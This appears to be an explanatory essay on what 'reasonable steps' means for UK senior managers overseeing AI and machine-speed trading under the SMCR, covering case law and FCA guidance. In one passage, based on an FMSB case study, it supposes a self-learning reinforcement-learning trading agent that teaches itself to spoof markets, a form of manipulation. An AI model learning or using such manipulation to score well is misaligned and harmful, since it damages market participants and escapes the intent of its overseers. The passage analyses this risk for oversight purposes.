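# What "reasonable steps" could mean for senior managers overseeing machine-speed AI trading, and why regulators have not defined it

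## AI trading at machine speed and the people answerable for it

Algorithmic trading is the use of computer programs to place, change and cancel orders in financial markets. The fastest programs do this thousands of times a second. "Machine-speed trading" here means trading too fast for a person to review each decision. Firms increasingly build parts of trading programs by training a model on data instead of writing out every rule. An AI trading system is one whose behaviour comes wholly or partly from such training.

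Two regulators in the United Kingdom share oversight of the firms that run these systems. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how financial firms behave and how markets work. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises banks and insurers. Both apply the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR), which makes named individuals answerable for defined areas of a firm's business. A senior manager is someone a regulator has approved to hold a senior management function, with a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that person's area, the regulator can sanction them personally for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

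Firms that trade by algorithm also have their own detailed organisational rules, known as RTS 6. The European Union made these rules, and the UK kept them after Brexit.

### The path of one order

An order that reaches the market in less than a thousandth of a second still passes through several stages, which a case study in the Financial Markets Standards Board's *AI in Trading* (2026) describes. The Board (FMSB) is a private body in which market participants agree on good practice, and it based the paper on discussions with its members. The firm in the case study quotes clients and trading venues the prices at which it will buy and sell currencies. An order for shares or futures takes much the same route to an exchange.

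The system first takes in market prices, the firm's own positions, and text such as news, central bank material and analysts' reports. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, turns the text into signals about market mood. Language models are slow for this kind of trading, so the firm keeps their output several steps away from any client or trading venue. A second layer of models uses the signals to predict prices, compares the firm's positions with the risk it is willing to carry, and estimates what a trade would cost.

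An execution algorithm then works out how, where and when to trade. In the case study, it relies partly on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and shifts towards the actions that score well. Before the order leaves the firm, automatic checks called pre-trade controls block it if it falls outside set limits on price, size or position. These checks sit outside the AI part of the system, so they apply regardless of what the model produced or why. An order that passes goes to the exchange, which matches it with someone else's.

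The times below are order-of-magnitude figures for a fast firm with servers in the exchange's data centre. They vary a good deal between firms, venues and strategies. A microsecond is a millionth of a second.

| Stage | Rough time | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Market data arrives | Microseconds to tens of microseconds | Choose the data feeds beforehand; disconnect a faulty one |
| Model produces a forecast | Microseconds for a small model, milliseconds for a large one, often a second or more for a language model | Test and approve the model beforehand; switch it off |
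| Algorithm decides on an order | Microseconds | Set its objective and parameters beforehand |
| Pre-trade control checks the order | About a microsecond in dedicated hardware, longer in software | Set the limits beforehand; investigate a blocked order |
| Exchange receives and matches it | Tens to hundreds of microseconds | Cancel an order that has not yet traded |

A person needs about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, even with no judgement involved. A system that gets from data to order in 250 microseconds can do so a thousand times in that interval, so nobody can intervene between the forecast and the order. People can instead choose the model and the limits before trading starts, watch totals such as losses and order counts while it runs, and go through the records afterwards.

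Plenty of AI in finance works slowly enough for people to intervene. A model that recommends once a day which shares to hold leaves hours for someone to disagree with it. A firm can also choose to slow its trading, for instance by requiring a trader to approve every order above a certain size, though the price may have moved by the time the order is approved.

### Four kinds of trading system

How much a person can know in advance depends on how the system came by its behaviour.

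A rule-based algorithm does what its programmers wrote. If the rule is to sell a tenth of the holding every six minutes unless the price has dropped by 2%, a reviewer can read it and work out what the program will do in a given case. This doesn't make such programs safe. FMSB points out that ordinary trading technology has already produced flash crashes, which are sudden and violent price falls, without AI.

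Other systems learn only during training. The developers fit a model to past data and then fix its parameters, the internal numbers that turn inputs into outputs. The firm therefore trades with the same model it tested until someone releases a new version. But no one wrote the model's rule down, and if the model is complex, even the developers may be unable to say why it forecast a fall at a particular moment. FMSB proposes putting less effort into explaining how the model works internally and more into checking its outputs, since anyone can compare a price forecast with the price that followed.

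A system that keeps learning changes its parameters while it trades, so the version running in the afternoon may differ from the one that passed its tests. A second FMSB case study describes two corporate bond dealers that each run a reinforcement-learning agent, which adjusts its own quotes and order sizes with limited human input. Both agents might react to the same signal and withdraw from the market together, worsening a price swing. One agent might respond to a price movement caused by its own trades as if it were news, and trade more aggressively. It might also learn that its real orders fill more easily when it places large orders on the opposite side of the market and quickly cancels them. It would then be spoofing, a form of market manipulation, without anyone at the firm having chosen to do so.

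FMSB presents the spoofing case as conceptually possible but does not report that it has happened. It concedes that this much autonomy would create difficulties under the existing rules over how to test a system and whether its controls are reasonably designed. The distinction between such systems and frozen ones is also less sharp than it sounds. In the currency example, the forecasting models also update on live market data, though no one would describe that firm's system as teaching itself to trade. It is probably more useful to ask how far a system's behaviour can drift between tests.

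Then there are agents built on language models. Such an agent takes an instruction in ordinary words, plans a series of steps and carries them out through other software: it might read a research note, look up a position and submit an order. It is too slow to compete over microseconds. It could still outpace its reviewers if a firm ran many copies at once, or let it adjust the settings of a faster algorithm. In February 2026 FMSB knew of no generative AI, the family that includes language models, in direct trading applications. (The word "agent" causes some confusion here, because the bond dealers' learning programs carry the same name and are a quite different technology.)

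### In the loop and on the loop

A human is "in the loop" if they approve each decision before it takes effect, and "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while they watch and can intervene.

Machine-speed trading rules out the first arrangement, except for orders the firm holds back. FMSB describes the second as current practice, with controls that do not rely on AI surrounding the trading system and human traders holding the final power to intervene.

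Being on the loop gives less protection than it might seem to. Suppose a faulty algorithm sends 500 orders a second, and its supervisor needs ten seconds to notice the alert, understand it and use the kill function, which cancels all open orders at once and stops new ones. By then, 5,000 orders have gone out. Only the pre-trade controls can limit the damage during those ten seconds, and someone has to set them before the trading day begins.

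The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records three meetings in late 2025 at which participants from banks and insurers said that AI agents in general were straining the idea of a human in the loop. Several wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and guardrails. Hong Kong's securities regulator wants controls in proportion to an AI application's authority and potential impact, but does not insist that a person sign off every output or action, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查*, a Chinese-language news report.

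### How far firms use AI to trade

The broadest recent figures for the UK come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth such survey by the Bank and the FCA, published on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 firms that responded use AI. The detailed questions about agents were in a longer questionnaire that 105 firms completed. Of those firms, 80% have deployed agents and another 14% plan to within a year.

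Most of these agents advise people, and the same 80% of firms use them to support decisions that people make and execute. In 46% of firms, some agents carry out actions within predefined rules, and in 22%, some act by themselves but need a person's approval for certain steps. One firm can appear in several of these groups. Only 2%, or about two of the 105 firms, have agents with broad autonomy, which start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time.

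No more than 9% of respondents use agents to execute trades or expect to within the year. The survey found the same reluctance to let agents initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Financial Times of 13 November, lists JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater as firms that do not let AI decide trades on its own.

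The 9% figure counts firms with agents, so it does not measure how much trading in London uses AI. A trained model that forecasts prices inside an execution algorithm is not normally an agent in this sense, so a firm could truthfully report no trading agents and still trade all day on the output of such models. FMSB says that many firms already rely on automated processes for most of their trading decisions and are adding AI to them. Its members most often mention using AI as an input, for example to forecast price or volume, which an ordinary algorithm then acts on. Some firms also use AI to choose the venue for an order or to split a large order into smaller ones. A bank can therefore say that AI does not decide its trades even when AI influences when and where most of them happen. FMSB gives no figures for these uses, and its assurance that none of the systems is fully autonomous is the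 industry's own account, since its members run them.

The survey results are also self-reported. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that they describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector, and that the rise from 75% of firms using AI in 2024 should be interpreted carefully because both the respondents and the questions changed. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) notes that ten respondents account for 43% of all the AI systems reported and 62% of those that firms rated most material. The percentage of firms is therefore a poor guide to the percentage of activity. If one very large dealer handed execution to agents, the survey figure would rise by about one point, but the effect on the market could be far greater.

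Some of the answers are relevant to what a senior manager could know. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 94% have firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half report ongoing monitoring or periodic review of systems in use. 77% rely on deep technical understanding for systems they built themselves, compared with 24% for systems bought from outside suppliers, where most firms rely on the vendor's assurances and the contract.

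### The senior manager's position

Senior managers have always answered for decisions that other people took. Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, made a related point in a November 2026 speech. According to Legal 500's summary, he argued that AI agents may bring a new age of delegation, but that people have long delegated and have long faced the risk that a delegate's aims differ from their own.

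Thirty years ago, as now, a head of trading did not approve each trade, but a trader decided on each one, could be asked about it the next morning and might lose their job over it. When AI trades at machine speed, no trader makes that decision. An investigator who traces a bad order back finds a model's output, and then the people who chose the model, set its limits and watched the screens.

The FCA's examples of good practice from October 2026 include senior managers taking reasonable steps to understand and mitigate AI risks in their areas, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. If an AI trading system breaks a market rule, the regulator will judge the senior manager by the steps they took, even though they made none of the system's individual trading decisions.

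## What the law means by reasonable steps

A senior manager's liability for a breach in their area comes from a statutory provision called the duty of responsibility. It covers everything from mortgage sales to share trading, and Parliament has not made a separate version for algorithms. A manager who oversees an AI trading system therefore faces a general test that is ten years old. Official guidance covers the test, and decided cases cover closely related rules, but neither of the two most useful cases involved a system that learns.

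### The duty of responsibility

The duty of responsibility is in sections 66A and 66B of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*. Section 66A governs action by the FCA and section 66B action by the PRA, in almost the same words. Each section sets out three kinds of misconduct, and the duty is the third, condition C.

To use condition C, a regulator has to establish that the firm broke a "relevant requirement". The term covers the Act, the rules that the regulators make under it, and certain other legislation. If an AI trading system loses £50 million without the firm breaking a relevant requirement, condition C does not apply. But many of the rules are about controls. One requires a firm to take reasonable care to establish and maintain systems and controls appropriate to its business, so a regulator can sometimes find a breach in how the firm ran the trading system without showing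 that any particular order was unlawful.

The senior manager can dispute this element even if the firm has admitted it. A finding by a court, a tribunal or the FCA's decision committee does not bind a manager who took no part in those proceedings, under *DEPP 6.2 Deciding whether to take action*, part of the FCA's manual on enforcement decisions and penalties.

The regulator must also show that the person was a senior manager at the time and was responsible for managing any of the activities in which the breach occurred. The FCA starts with the manager's statement of responsibilities and the firm's responsibilities map, which records who is responsible for what. It then checks these against how the firm worked in practice, using minutes, emails, telephone recordings and organisation charts. Since responsibility for "any" of the activities is enough, one breach caused by a trading system could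 implicate several senior managers.

The regulator must show that the manager did not take the steps that someone in their position "could reasonably be expected to take to avoid the contravention occurring (or continuing)". The FCA interprets these as the steps that a competent senior manager would have taken at that time, in that individual's position, with that role and those responsibilities, in all the circumstances. A manager can therefore meet the standard without being exceptional, and is judged without hindsight.

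The words "or continuing" matter a good deal for machine-speed trading. A burst of faulty orders can begin and end before anyone has read the alert, so the manager can be judged only on the steps taken beforehand. If a system gradually learned to spoof, the breach might last for weeks, and the manager's response to the first odd patterns would count as well. Either way, a manager who took reasonable steps is not guilty of misconduct merely because the breach happened. The regulator may not have to prove that the missing steps would have worked.

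Even if the regulator establishes all of this, it must also be satisfied that action is appropriate in the circumstances. It can then impose a fine of whatever size it considers appropriate, suspend the manager's approval or attach conditions to it for up to two years, limit how long the approval lasts, or publish a statement of misconduct. It has six years to start proceedings from the day it first knew of the misconduct or had information from which it could reasonably infer it. A manager could therefore face questions in 2032 about a model version that the firm replaced in 2026. The manager can refer the regulator's decision to the Upper Tribunal, an independent court.

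### The burden of proof

After the financial crisis, Parliament originally passed a harsher rule in the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013. The regulator would have had to show only that the firm had broken a rule in the manager's area. The manager would then have been guilty of misconduct unless they satisfied the regulator that they had taken reasonable steps.

The Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016 reversed this. Section 25, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Misconduct* (2016), made failure to take reasonable steps one of the elements of misconduct that the regulator must prove. The duty took effect in this form in May 2016, and no senior manager had to defend themselves under the earlier version. The FCA confirms in its guidance that it bears the burden of proof.

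AI trading may make the change matter more than Parliament could have foreseen. If nobody could reconstruct why a model sent a particular run of orders, a manager under the 2013 version might have struggled to prove that their precautions were adequate. That uncertainty should now count against the regulator.

This offers managers little comfort, though, because the dispute is about what the manager did, and minutes, emails and test reports can settle that even when the model's behaviour remains unexplained. The FCA's list of failings includes not ensuring adequate reporting, so a missing record can become part of the regulator's evidence.

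### The conduct rules and the other route to a sanction

Instead of relying on the duty of responsibility, a regulator can use Condition A, which applies to anyone who breaks the conduct rules that the FCA or PRA makes for individuals. Some of these rules are specific to senior managers, who must take reasonable steps to ensure that the business they are responsible for is controlled effectively and complies with regulatory requirements. If they delegate, they must take reasonable steps to choose an appropriate person and oversee that person effectively. They must also disclose information that a regulator would reasonably expect to receive. *How senior management in regulated finance can comply with dual regulation*, a guide by the law firm Doyle Clayton, calls these requirements "incredibly broad".

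None of them depends on a breach by the firm. A head of trading might hand oversight of an AI trading system to a deputy and never ask for a report on it. If the pre-trade controls hold and the firm breaks no rule, condition C is not met, but the head of trading may still have broken the conduct rule on delegation.

Condition B covers people who were "knowingly concerned" in the firm's breach. It suits a manager who knew that traders were manipulating prices, but fits poorly when the manager did not know what a model had learned to do.

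| Route | Must the firm have broken a rule? | What the regulator must show about the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Condition A: conduct rules | No | They broke a rule about their own conduct |
| Condition B: knowing concern | Yes | They were knowingly concerned in the firm's breach |
| Condition C: duty of responsibility | Yes | They were responsible for the activity and did not take reasonable steps |

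In its *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* (2017), the FCA reserved the right to use any of these routes or a combination of all three. In a conduct-rule case, it still needs evidence of personal fault, which it defines as behaviour that was deliberate or fell below the standard that would have been reasonable in all the circumstances at the time. It undertakes not to discipline people simply for the acts of others, provided they delegated and supervised properly. A manager is also not in breach if they assessed the available information with due care, reached a reasonable conclusion and acted on it. The arguments in a conduct-rule case are therefore likely to resemble those under the duty of responsibility, although the regulator has less to prove first.

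### Sorting the FCA's factors

The FCA's guidance lists 18 considerations for cases under the duty of responsibility. The list is not exhaustive, and the FCA does not rank or weight the considerations. Most apply to AI trading with little adjustment, as these examples show.

| What the FCA considers | What it might involve for an AI trading system |
|---|---|
| Executive or non-executive role | Closer involvement from a head of trading than from a non-executive director |
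| Nature, scale and complexity of the business | Heavier controls at a dealer with 200 models than at a fund with one |
| Known regulatory concerns | Acting on a supervisor's letter about poor testing |
| Other legal obligations | Directors' duties under company law, which are the same with or without AI |
| Reporting lines | Staff know whom to call when trading looks wrong at 8.01 in the morning |
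| Time in the role and handovers, which account for three of the 18 | A new manager receives a list of live models, known faults and pending changes |
| Collective decisions | Reading the test results before a committee approves a model |
| The firm's procedures | Refusing to skip an approval because a release is urgent |
| Systems and controls | Working pre-trade controls and a kill function |
| Independent expert opinion, where appropriate | An outside review of a model that the manager cannot assess |
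| Expansion of the business and unusually profitable activity | Checking the risks before doubling a position limit, and asking why one algorithm earns so much |

The last row would be useful to an investigator. The FCA had in mind the star trader whose profits nobody wanted to question. A manager faces the same temptation not to question an algorithm that makes money for reasons no one can explain.

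Delegation fits less well, because the FCA considers whether the manager delegated to an appropriate person with the necessary "capacity, competence, knowledge, seniority and skill". A model has no seniority and can't be held to account. The more natural reading is that the manager delegates to the people who build, test and run the system, and has to choose and oversee them well. But the FCA also looks for policies to review the competence of each individual member of staff, which used to include the trader who decided on the trades. Those policies still cover the engineers, but the model that now makes the trading decisions needs some other kind of assessment.

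A senior manager does not have to be an expert in everything they oversee, and one who isn't can meet the FCA's expectations by seeking an adequate explanation from someone who is. The guidance assumes that someone can give one, which may not be true of a complex trained model. The manager may have to rely instead on an explanation of the model's tests and limits, and the FCA's factors do not settle whether that is adequate.

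Several of the considerations concern whether the manager took reasonable care over the available information, reached a reasonable conclusion, and corroborated or challenged the information where appropriate. A trading system may log millions of events a day. All of them are technically available, but in practice the manager sees a handful of charts and alerts that someone chose months earlier. Much of the care therefore has to go into choosing what the charts will show. The FCA also expects a manager to assess the governance and risk controls when taking on a responsibility and to monitor them afterwards. For a system that keeps learning, that initial assessment goes out of date faster than it would for a fixed program.

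A manager who knows or should know of a suspected problem has to take reasonable steps to see that the firm deals with it in a "timely and appropriate manner". Ten minutes would be a very quick response to a complaint about a mortgage adviser, but a trading system sending 500 orders a second would send 300,000 in that time. Either the automatic limits have to respond in time, or the manager has to be willing to have the system switched off before anyone understands the problem.

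Walker Morris' *The Duty of Responsibility and demonstrating reasonable steps*, another law firm's guide, says the flexibility is intentional because what is reasonable varies with the firm, the job and the problem. A manager can still gain some certainty in advance. The FCA will not take action over behaviour it considers in line with its guidance, other material it has published to support its rulebook, or industry guidance it has confirmed, as long as the material was current at the time. A published statement about AI trading could therefore protect people who followed it. Without one, managers have to apply the 18 considerations themselves and depend on the FCA agreeing afterwards with how they did it.

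### Where the texts stand after the 2025 and 2026 reforms

The regulators and the Treasury have been revising the SMCR since consultations in July 2025, but so far they have not changed the statutory test. The PRA's *PS12/26* (2026) explains that the first phase consisted of limited changes that did not need new legislation. Most of the FCA's changes took effect on 24 April 2026. The FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) covers, among other topics, criminal record checks, temporary cover for absent managers, the conduct rules, statements of responsibilities and responsibilities maps. The statements and maps affect the duty indirectly, because the FCA uses them to decide who was responsible for what. The 18 considerations date from 2017 and were last revised in March 2025.

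In a second phase, a Bill introduced in May 2026 would go further by taking much of the detail out of the Act and letting the regulators write their own requirements, as National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) reports. The Treasury says in *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) that Parliament put detailed requirements into legislation at a time of low confidence in regulators. The FCA and PRA published their plans on 22 October. Responses are due by 22 January 2027, and the regulators intend to issue final rules in the second half of that year.

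The duty of responsibility and the conduct rules would remain in force. *The End Of Certification?* (2026), a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, notes that both would apply even to senior managers whom firms could appoint by notifying the regulator, without prior approval. Two changes could still affect who is accountable for an AI trading system and how.

One proposed change would remove the SMF18 category of senior manager, which is for people with overall responsibility for an area that no other senior role covers. Their responsibilities would pass to other senior managers, and the FCA proposes to let firms make greater use of delegation and layers of management to demonstrate accountability. If an SMF18 currently answers for algorithmic trading, that responsibility may move to someone further from the system, who would need more help to understand it.

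The other is the end of certification, under which firms check every year that staff in certain risky jobs are fit to do them. Firms would instead check on appointment and whenever they had a reason to. The FCA's factor about reviewing staff competence is not part of certification, so a senior manager would need some other record that the people running the models were competent.

### Pottage: dealing with problems as they arise

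In *Pottage v FSA*, decided in April 2012, the Upper Tribunal considered a manager who had acted on each problem but, according to the regulator, had been too slow to see what the problems meant taken together.

John Pottage became chief executive of the London wealth management business of the Swiss bank UBS in September 2006. Employees there made unauthorised trades with customers' money on at least 39 accounts. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, fined UBS £8 million in 2009 for the weak controls that had allowed this, and later decided to fine Pottage £100,000. It argued that he should have examined the controls more thoroughly when he arrived, and that a series of operational and compliance problems over the following months should have alerted him to deeper flaws. It did not claim that he had taken part in the trades. Pottage ordered a wide-ranging review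 in July 2007, but the FSA thought a reasonable chief executive would have ordered it sooner.

The Tribunal disagreed. It looked at what Pottage had known and done at each stage, and found that he had responded reasonably to the problems as they came up. It was not persuaded that their nature or extent had called for a complete overhaul any earlier. It also did not expect a chief executive to design and test the controls personally. He could rely on specialists in risk, compliance and operations for that, as long as he oversaw them and did not accept every assurance at face value.

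The same argument could arise over an AI trading system. A model hits a price limit in March, has a batch of orders rejected in May and trades oddly around a holiday in June. The team finds a separate cause each time and fixes it. In August the system disrupts the market, and the earlier incidents now look like a pattern. *Pottage* supports a manager who can show that a competent person would not have seen the pattern in June. That support may be weaker than it once was, because software can now search incident logs for connections that a chief executive in 2007 would have had to spot unaided. If competent managers routinely use such software, the standard rises to include its use.

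The case also predates the SMCR. The Tribunal applied an older principle that required people in senior roles to take reasonable steps to ensure their business complied with regulatory requirements. Today's conduct rule on compliance has almost the same wording, which is why lawyers still rely on the decision.

### Abarca: accepting an assurance

Carlos Abarca was chief information officer of TSB, a British bank that moved its customers' records to a new computer platform over a weekend in April 2018. The data transferred successfully, but the platform failed. Customers had trouble using branches, telephone banking, the website and the app, and TSB did not return to normal until December. SABIS, an IT company owned by TSB's Spanish parent, had built the platform and ran it with the help of dozens of other suppliers. The FCA and PRA together fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. In April 2023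 the PRA fined Abarca £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he agreed to settle.

According to the PRA's final notice, Abarca broke the conduct rule on compliance by failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed and supervised the outsourcing properly. One warning came when the programme fell behind and TSB had to draw up a new plan in the autumn of 2017. The PRA considered that TSB should then have formally reassessed SABIS's ability to do the work, and that Abarca did not ensure that it did. Shortly before the move, SABIS confirmed in writing that it was ready. Its confirmation relied partly on statements from its own suppliers, some of which described what the suppliers expected to have in place rather than what they had finished. The PRA found that Abarca had not made sure TSB obtained sufficient assurance.

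Both men relied on other people, and neither had to do the specialists' work himself. Pottage won because the Tribunal was satisfied with how he had responded to what those people told him. Abarca fell short because he did not ensure that anyone checked the supplier's answer closely enough after a delay had cast doubt on the supplier. Most firms in the Bank of England's survey rely on similar assurances for the AI they buy. A letter stating that a model "will perform within agreed limits" is a prediction, and the manager who receives it needs to know what testing supports it. A major retraining could make an old assessment inadequate, as TSB's new plan did.

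Hindsight is harder to exclude in Abarca's case than in *Pottage*. The PRA based its criticism on facts that existed before the migration weekend, but it was writing five years after a very public failure, when any weakness in the supplier's confirmation was bound to stand out. Because Abarca settled, no tribunal tested whether a competent chief information officer would have behaved differently. The notice is good evidence of what the PRA expects, but it has less authority than a contested judgment on what the law requires.

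### The enforcement record

Neither case was brought under the duty of responsibility. By mid-2025, nine years after the duty came into force, neither regulator had published a final decision that used it against a senior manager, over algorithms, AI or anything else. This does not cover later decisions. Most investigations stay confidential unless they lead to a notice, so managers may have faced questions under the duty without the public hearing of it.

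The best-known early case under the SMCR was also a conduct-rule case. In 2018 the FCA and PRA fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, a total of £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower.

The nearest thing to a test of "reasonable steps" in automated trading is a case from May 2024, when the two regulators fined Citigroup's London trading business about £61.6 million but announced no action against a senior manager. Two years earlier, a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares had mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. The firm's controls blocked part of it, but $1.4 billion of shares were sold before he cancelled the rest. The original mistake was also a human one, and the software followed its instructions.

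The conduct rules probably help explain the lack of cases. They cover much of the same behaviour, and a regulator that uses them does not have to prove the firm's breach again against a manager who is entitled to dispute it.

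## The guidance regulators were asked for and what they published

The FCA's 18 considerations do not specify how much testing or supervision an AI system needs. Since 2022, firms, MPs and one of the FCA's directors have asked what "reasonable steps" means for AI. The FCA responded in October 2026 with a collection of examples. None of the examples described in lawyers' summaries concerns trading.

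### Early discussions, 2022 to 2025

In October 2022 the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA published DP5/22, a joint discussion paper on AI and machine learning. Regulators use discussion papers to collect views before deciding whether to propose anything. DP5/22 reviewed the existing rules, including those on senior managers, and asked whether they were adequate for AI. The regulators noted that no senior management function existed specifically for AI. A firm's head of operations was normally responsible for its technology.

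*What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI*, a guide by the law firm Foot Anstey, lists three options on which the FCA has sought views. The FCA could create a prescribed responsibility for AI, which firms would have to allocate to a named senior manager. It could have firms add AI to existing senior managers' statements of responsibilities. Or it could issue guidance on how the reasonable steps obligation extends to AI. Only the guidance would help a head of trading who already knows they are responsible for the trading system but not what they should do about it.

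The regulators received 54 responses and summarised them a year later in a feedback statement, FS2/23. Most respondents thought firms' existing governance and the SMCR could deal with the risks of AI, and most saw little use in a new prescribed responsibility. Some also wanted practical guidance on reasonable steps, since a firm can be content with who is responsible and still be unsure what that person has to do. Many respondents were regulated firms or their trade bodies, which had an interest in avoiding new duties, so their satisfaction with the existing rules is weaker evidence than their request for help in applying them.

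Respondents also suggested "live" guidance, which regulators would update periodically and illustrate with examples of best practice. The feedback statement contained no policy proposals, but what the FCA eventually published looks a lot like this suggestion.

The FCA's AI Update followed in April 2024. It matched the FCA's existing rules to the government's five principles for AI regulation, one of which was accountability and governance. According to Bird & Bird's *The FCA publishes its expectations of UK financial services firms*, the FCA reminded firms that they remain responsible for complying with its rules when they use AI, and can be held accountable if an AI system causes a breach. On accountability, the FCA pointed to the SMCR. This confirmed that the regime applied to AI, which few people had doubted, but the FCA did not explain what a manager should do.

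The question came up again in early 2025 at the FCA's AI Sprint, an event for firms, academics and technology companies. The law firm Linklaters reports that participants discussed accountability under the SMCR and wanted the FCA to explain how existing rules apply to AI. The FCA announced a service in which firms could test AI models with its support, but it did not change its position on rules. According to BCLP, another law firm, the FCA told Parliament's Treasury Committee later that year that its approach was still technology-neutral and based on principles and outcomes.

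### The Treasury Committee's request

The Treasury Committee is the group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA. In its report of 20 January 2026, it criticised all three for a wait-and-see approach to AI, which it thought could badly hurt consumers and damage financial stability.

The MPs asked the FCA for "comprehensive, practical guidance" by the end of 2026, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), a reprinted briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The guidance was to explain how existing consumer protection rules apply to firms' use of AI. It was also to cover accountability, including the "level of assurance expected from senior managers" under the SMCR for harm caused through AI.

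"Level of assurance" presumably means how confident a manager must be that a system will behave acceptably, and on what evidence. For an AI trading system, an answer might cover how long the firm should run a new model in simulation, who outside the development team should check the results, and how much the model can change before someone has to approve it again.

The Committee's request arose more from concern about consumers than about markets. Its separate recommendation that the Bank and the FCA run stress tests for an AI-driven market shock was closer to trading. Those tests would show how well firms could withstand a shock, but a head of trading would not learn from them what steps to take to avoid causing one.

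HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports an objection that the existing standard is unduly burdensome because it holds senior managers accountable for AI systems they do not fully understand. The FCA considers it reasonable to expect managers to understand the systems. If it intends to hold them to that, they have more reason to ask how much understanding is enough.

The FCA replied in March 2026. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), it committed to sharing examples of good and poor practice. This was narrower than the Committee's request. Guidance on a level of assurance would show managers where the threshold lies, or at least how to work it out. An example of good practice shows something one firm did that the regulator liked, but not whether doing less would also have been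 acceptable. A briefing by Addleshaw Goddard describes the commitment as an alternative to new rules, made because the regulators accepted that firms needed more clarity on how the existing ones apply.

The FCA ran an online survey in the second quarter of 2026 to collect material for its examples. It asked firms what was working well, where they were struggling and which topics to cover. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) expected the examples to serve as the FCA's practical benchmark.

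### Sheldon Mills's question

Also in January 2026, the FCA launched a review, led by Sheldon Mills, an executive director at the FCA, of how AI could reshape retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. In his launch speech, which the AI company Aveni quotes on its blog, Mills asked, "what does 'reasonable steps' look like when the model you rely on updates weekly"? He added that the model may include components that the firm does not directly control, and that it may behave differently as soon as new data arrives.

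A trading firm could have all of these problems at once. It might retrain its price-forecasting model every weekend, use a supplier's language model to process news, and let its execution algorithm adjust itself during the day. If its approval committee takes three weeks to review a model, the firm will have retrained the forecasting model three times before the committee decides. The manager must then either delay the updates, which may leave the firm trading on stale forecasts, or approve the process for updating the model rather than each version.

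Mills published his report, which made seven recommendations, in July 2026. Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes 'landmark' AI review* (2026) placed it in the context of the MPs' criticism of regulators. None of the summaries reports an answer to the question Mills had asked in January. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* describes the senior managers regime as unchanged, with clarification of how it will apply to autonomous AI expected later. PA Consulting reads the review as keeping the foundation of the SMCR while recognising that it must evolve. A lawyer at TLT concluded from the review that it becomes harder to say who is responsible as AI moves from assisting people to acting for them.

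The review would have been of limited use to trading firms anyway, because its remit was services to consumers, such as savings, loans and financial advice. A dealer that trades shares with other professionals would have had to adapt any answer to its own business.

TheCityUK, which represents UK financial services, told the Mills review that the FCA and firms should first work out which uses of AI most needed guidance. It asked for guidance that would preserve the flexibility of an outcomes-based regime, not for a rulebook. Machine-speed trading would have been a reasonable candidate for priority.

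### The October 2026 publication

The FCA published *AI in financial services: good practice and areas for improvement* on 19 October 2026. On the same day, Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, set out the FCA's wider approach in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026), a speech at Bloomberg's UK Policy Series.

The publication has three parts, on consumers, governance and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep running when something fails), and includes 20 short case studies. It applies to AI that a firm builds, buys, receives as part of another system or gives to staff to support their decisions, so AI trading systems are within its scope. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer emphasise that the examples create no new requirements, do not prescribe a single model and leave firms to decide what is proportionate. The FCA calls them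 "illustrative, non-exhaustive".

The governance part has an entry headed "Senior management function (SMF) and reasonable steps". National Law Review summarises the good practice as senior managers taking reasonable steps to understand and mitigate the AI risks in their areas, and seeking information and expertise where they need it. This would be circular as a definition, because it explains reasonable steps partly by repeating the term. The advice to seek expertise is more useful, but the FCA's guidance on the duty of responsibility already covered it.

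According to another law-firm summary, on Mondaq (2026), the FCA considers it good practice for individual senior managers to be accountable for AI in their business areas and to own its risks from the design stage onwards. They need not be experts in all the technical detail, but must understand enough to oversee and challenge its use. For a head of trading, owning the risks from the design stage would mean being involved when developers decide what the algorithm should maximise. If they reward it only for profit, a manager who first sees it at final approval may have missed the best opportunity to ask what else it could learn to do.

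The areas for improvement concern firms more than individual managers. Some firms introduced AI tools before deciding who would govern them. When risks appeared, staff had no clear way to escalate problems or challenge decisions, and adding governance later left gaps in accountability. Others had no formal process to test, challenge and approve uses of AI, which left gaps in their records. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) adds that some firms did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed.

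These failings would be just as serious in a trading firm. Suppose a junior risk analyst notices that an algorithm is cancelling far more orders than usual. If nobody has decided who can switch it off, the analyst may spend ten minutes finding someone willing to decide. It would probably be better to let the analyst stop the algorithm and explain afterwards. The FCA also wants compliance, risk and audit staff to have the expertise to challenge AI and the authority to intervene.

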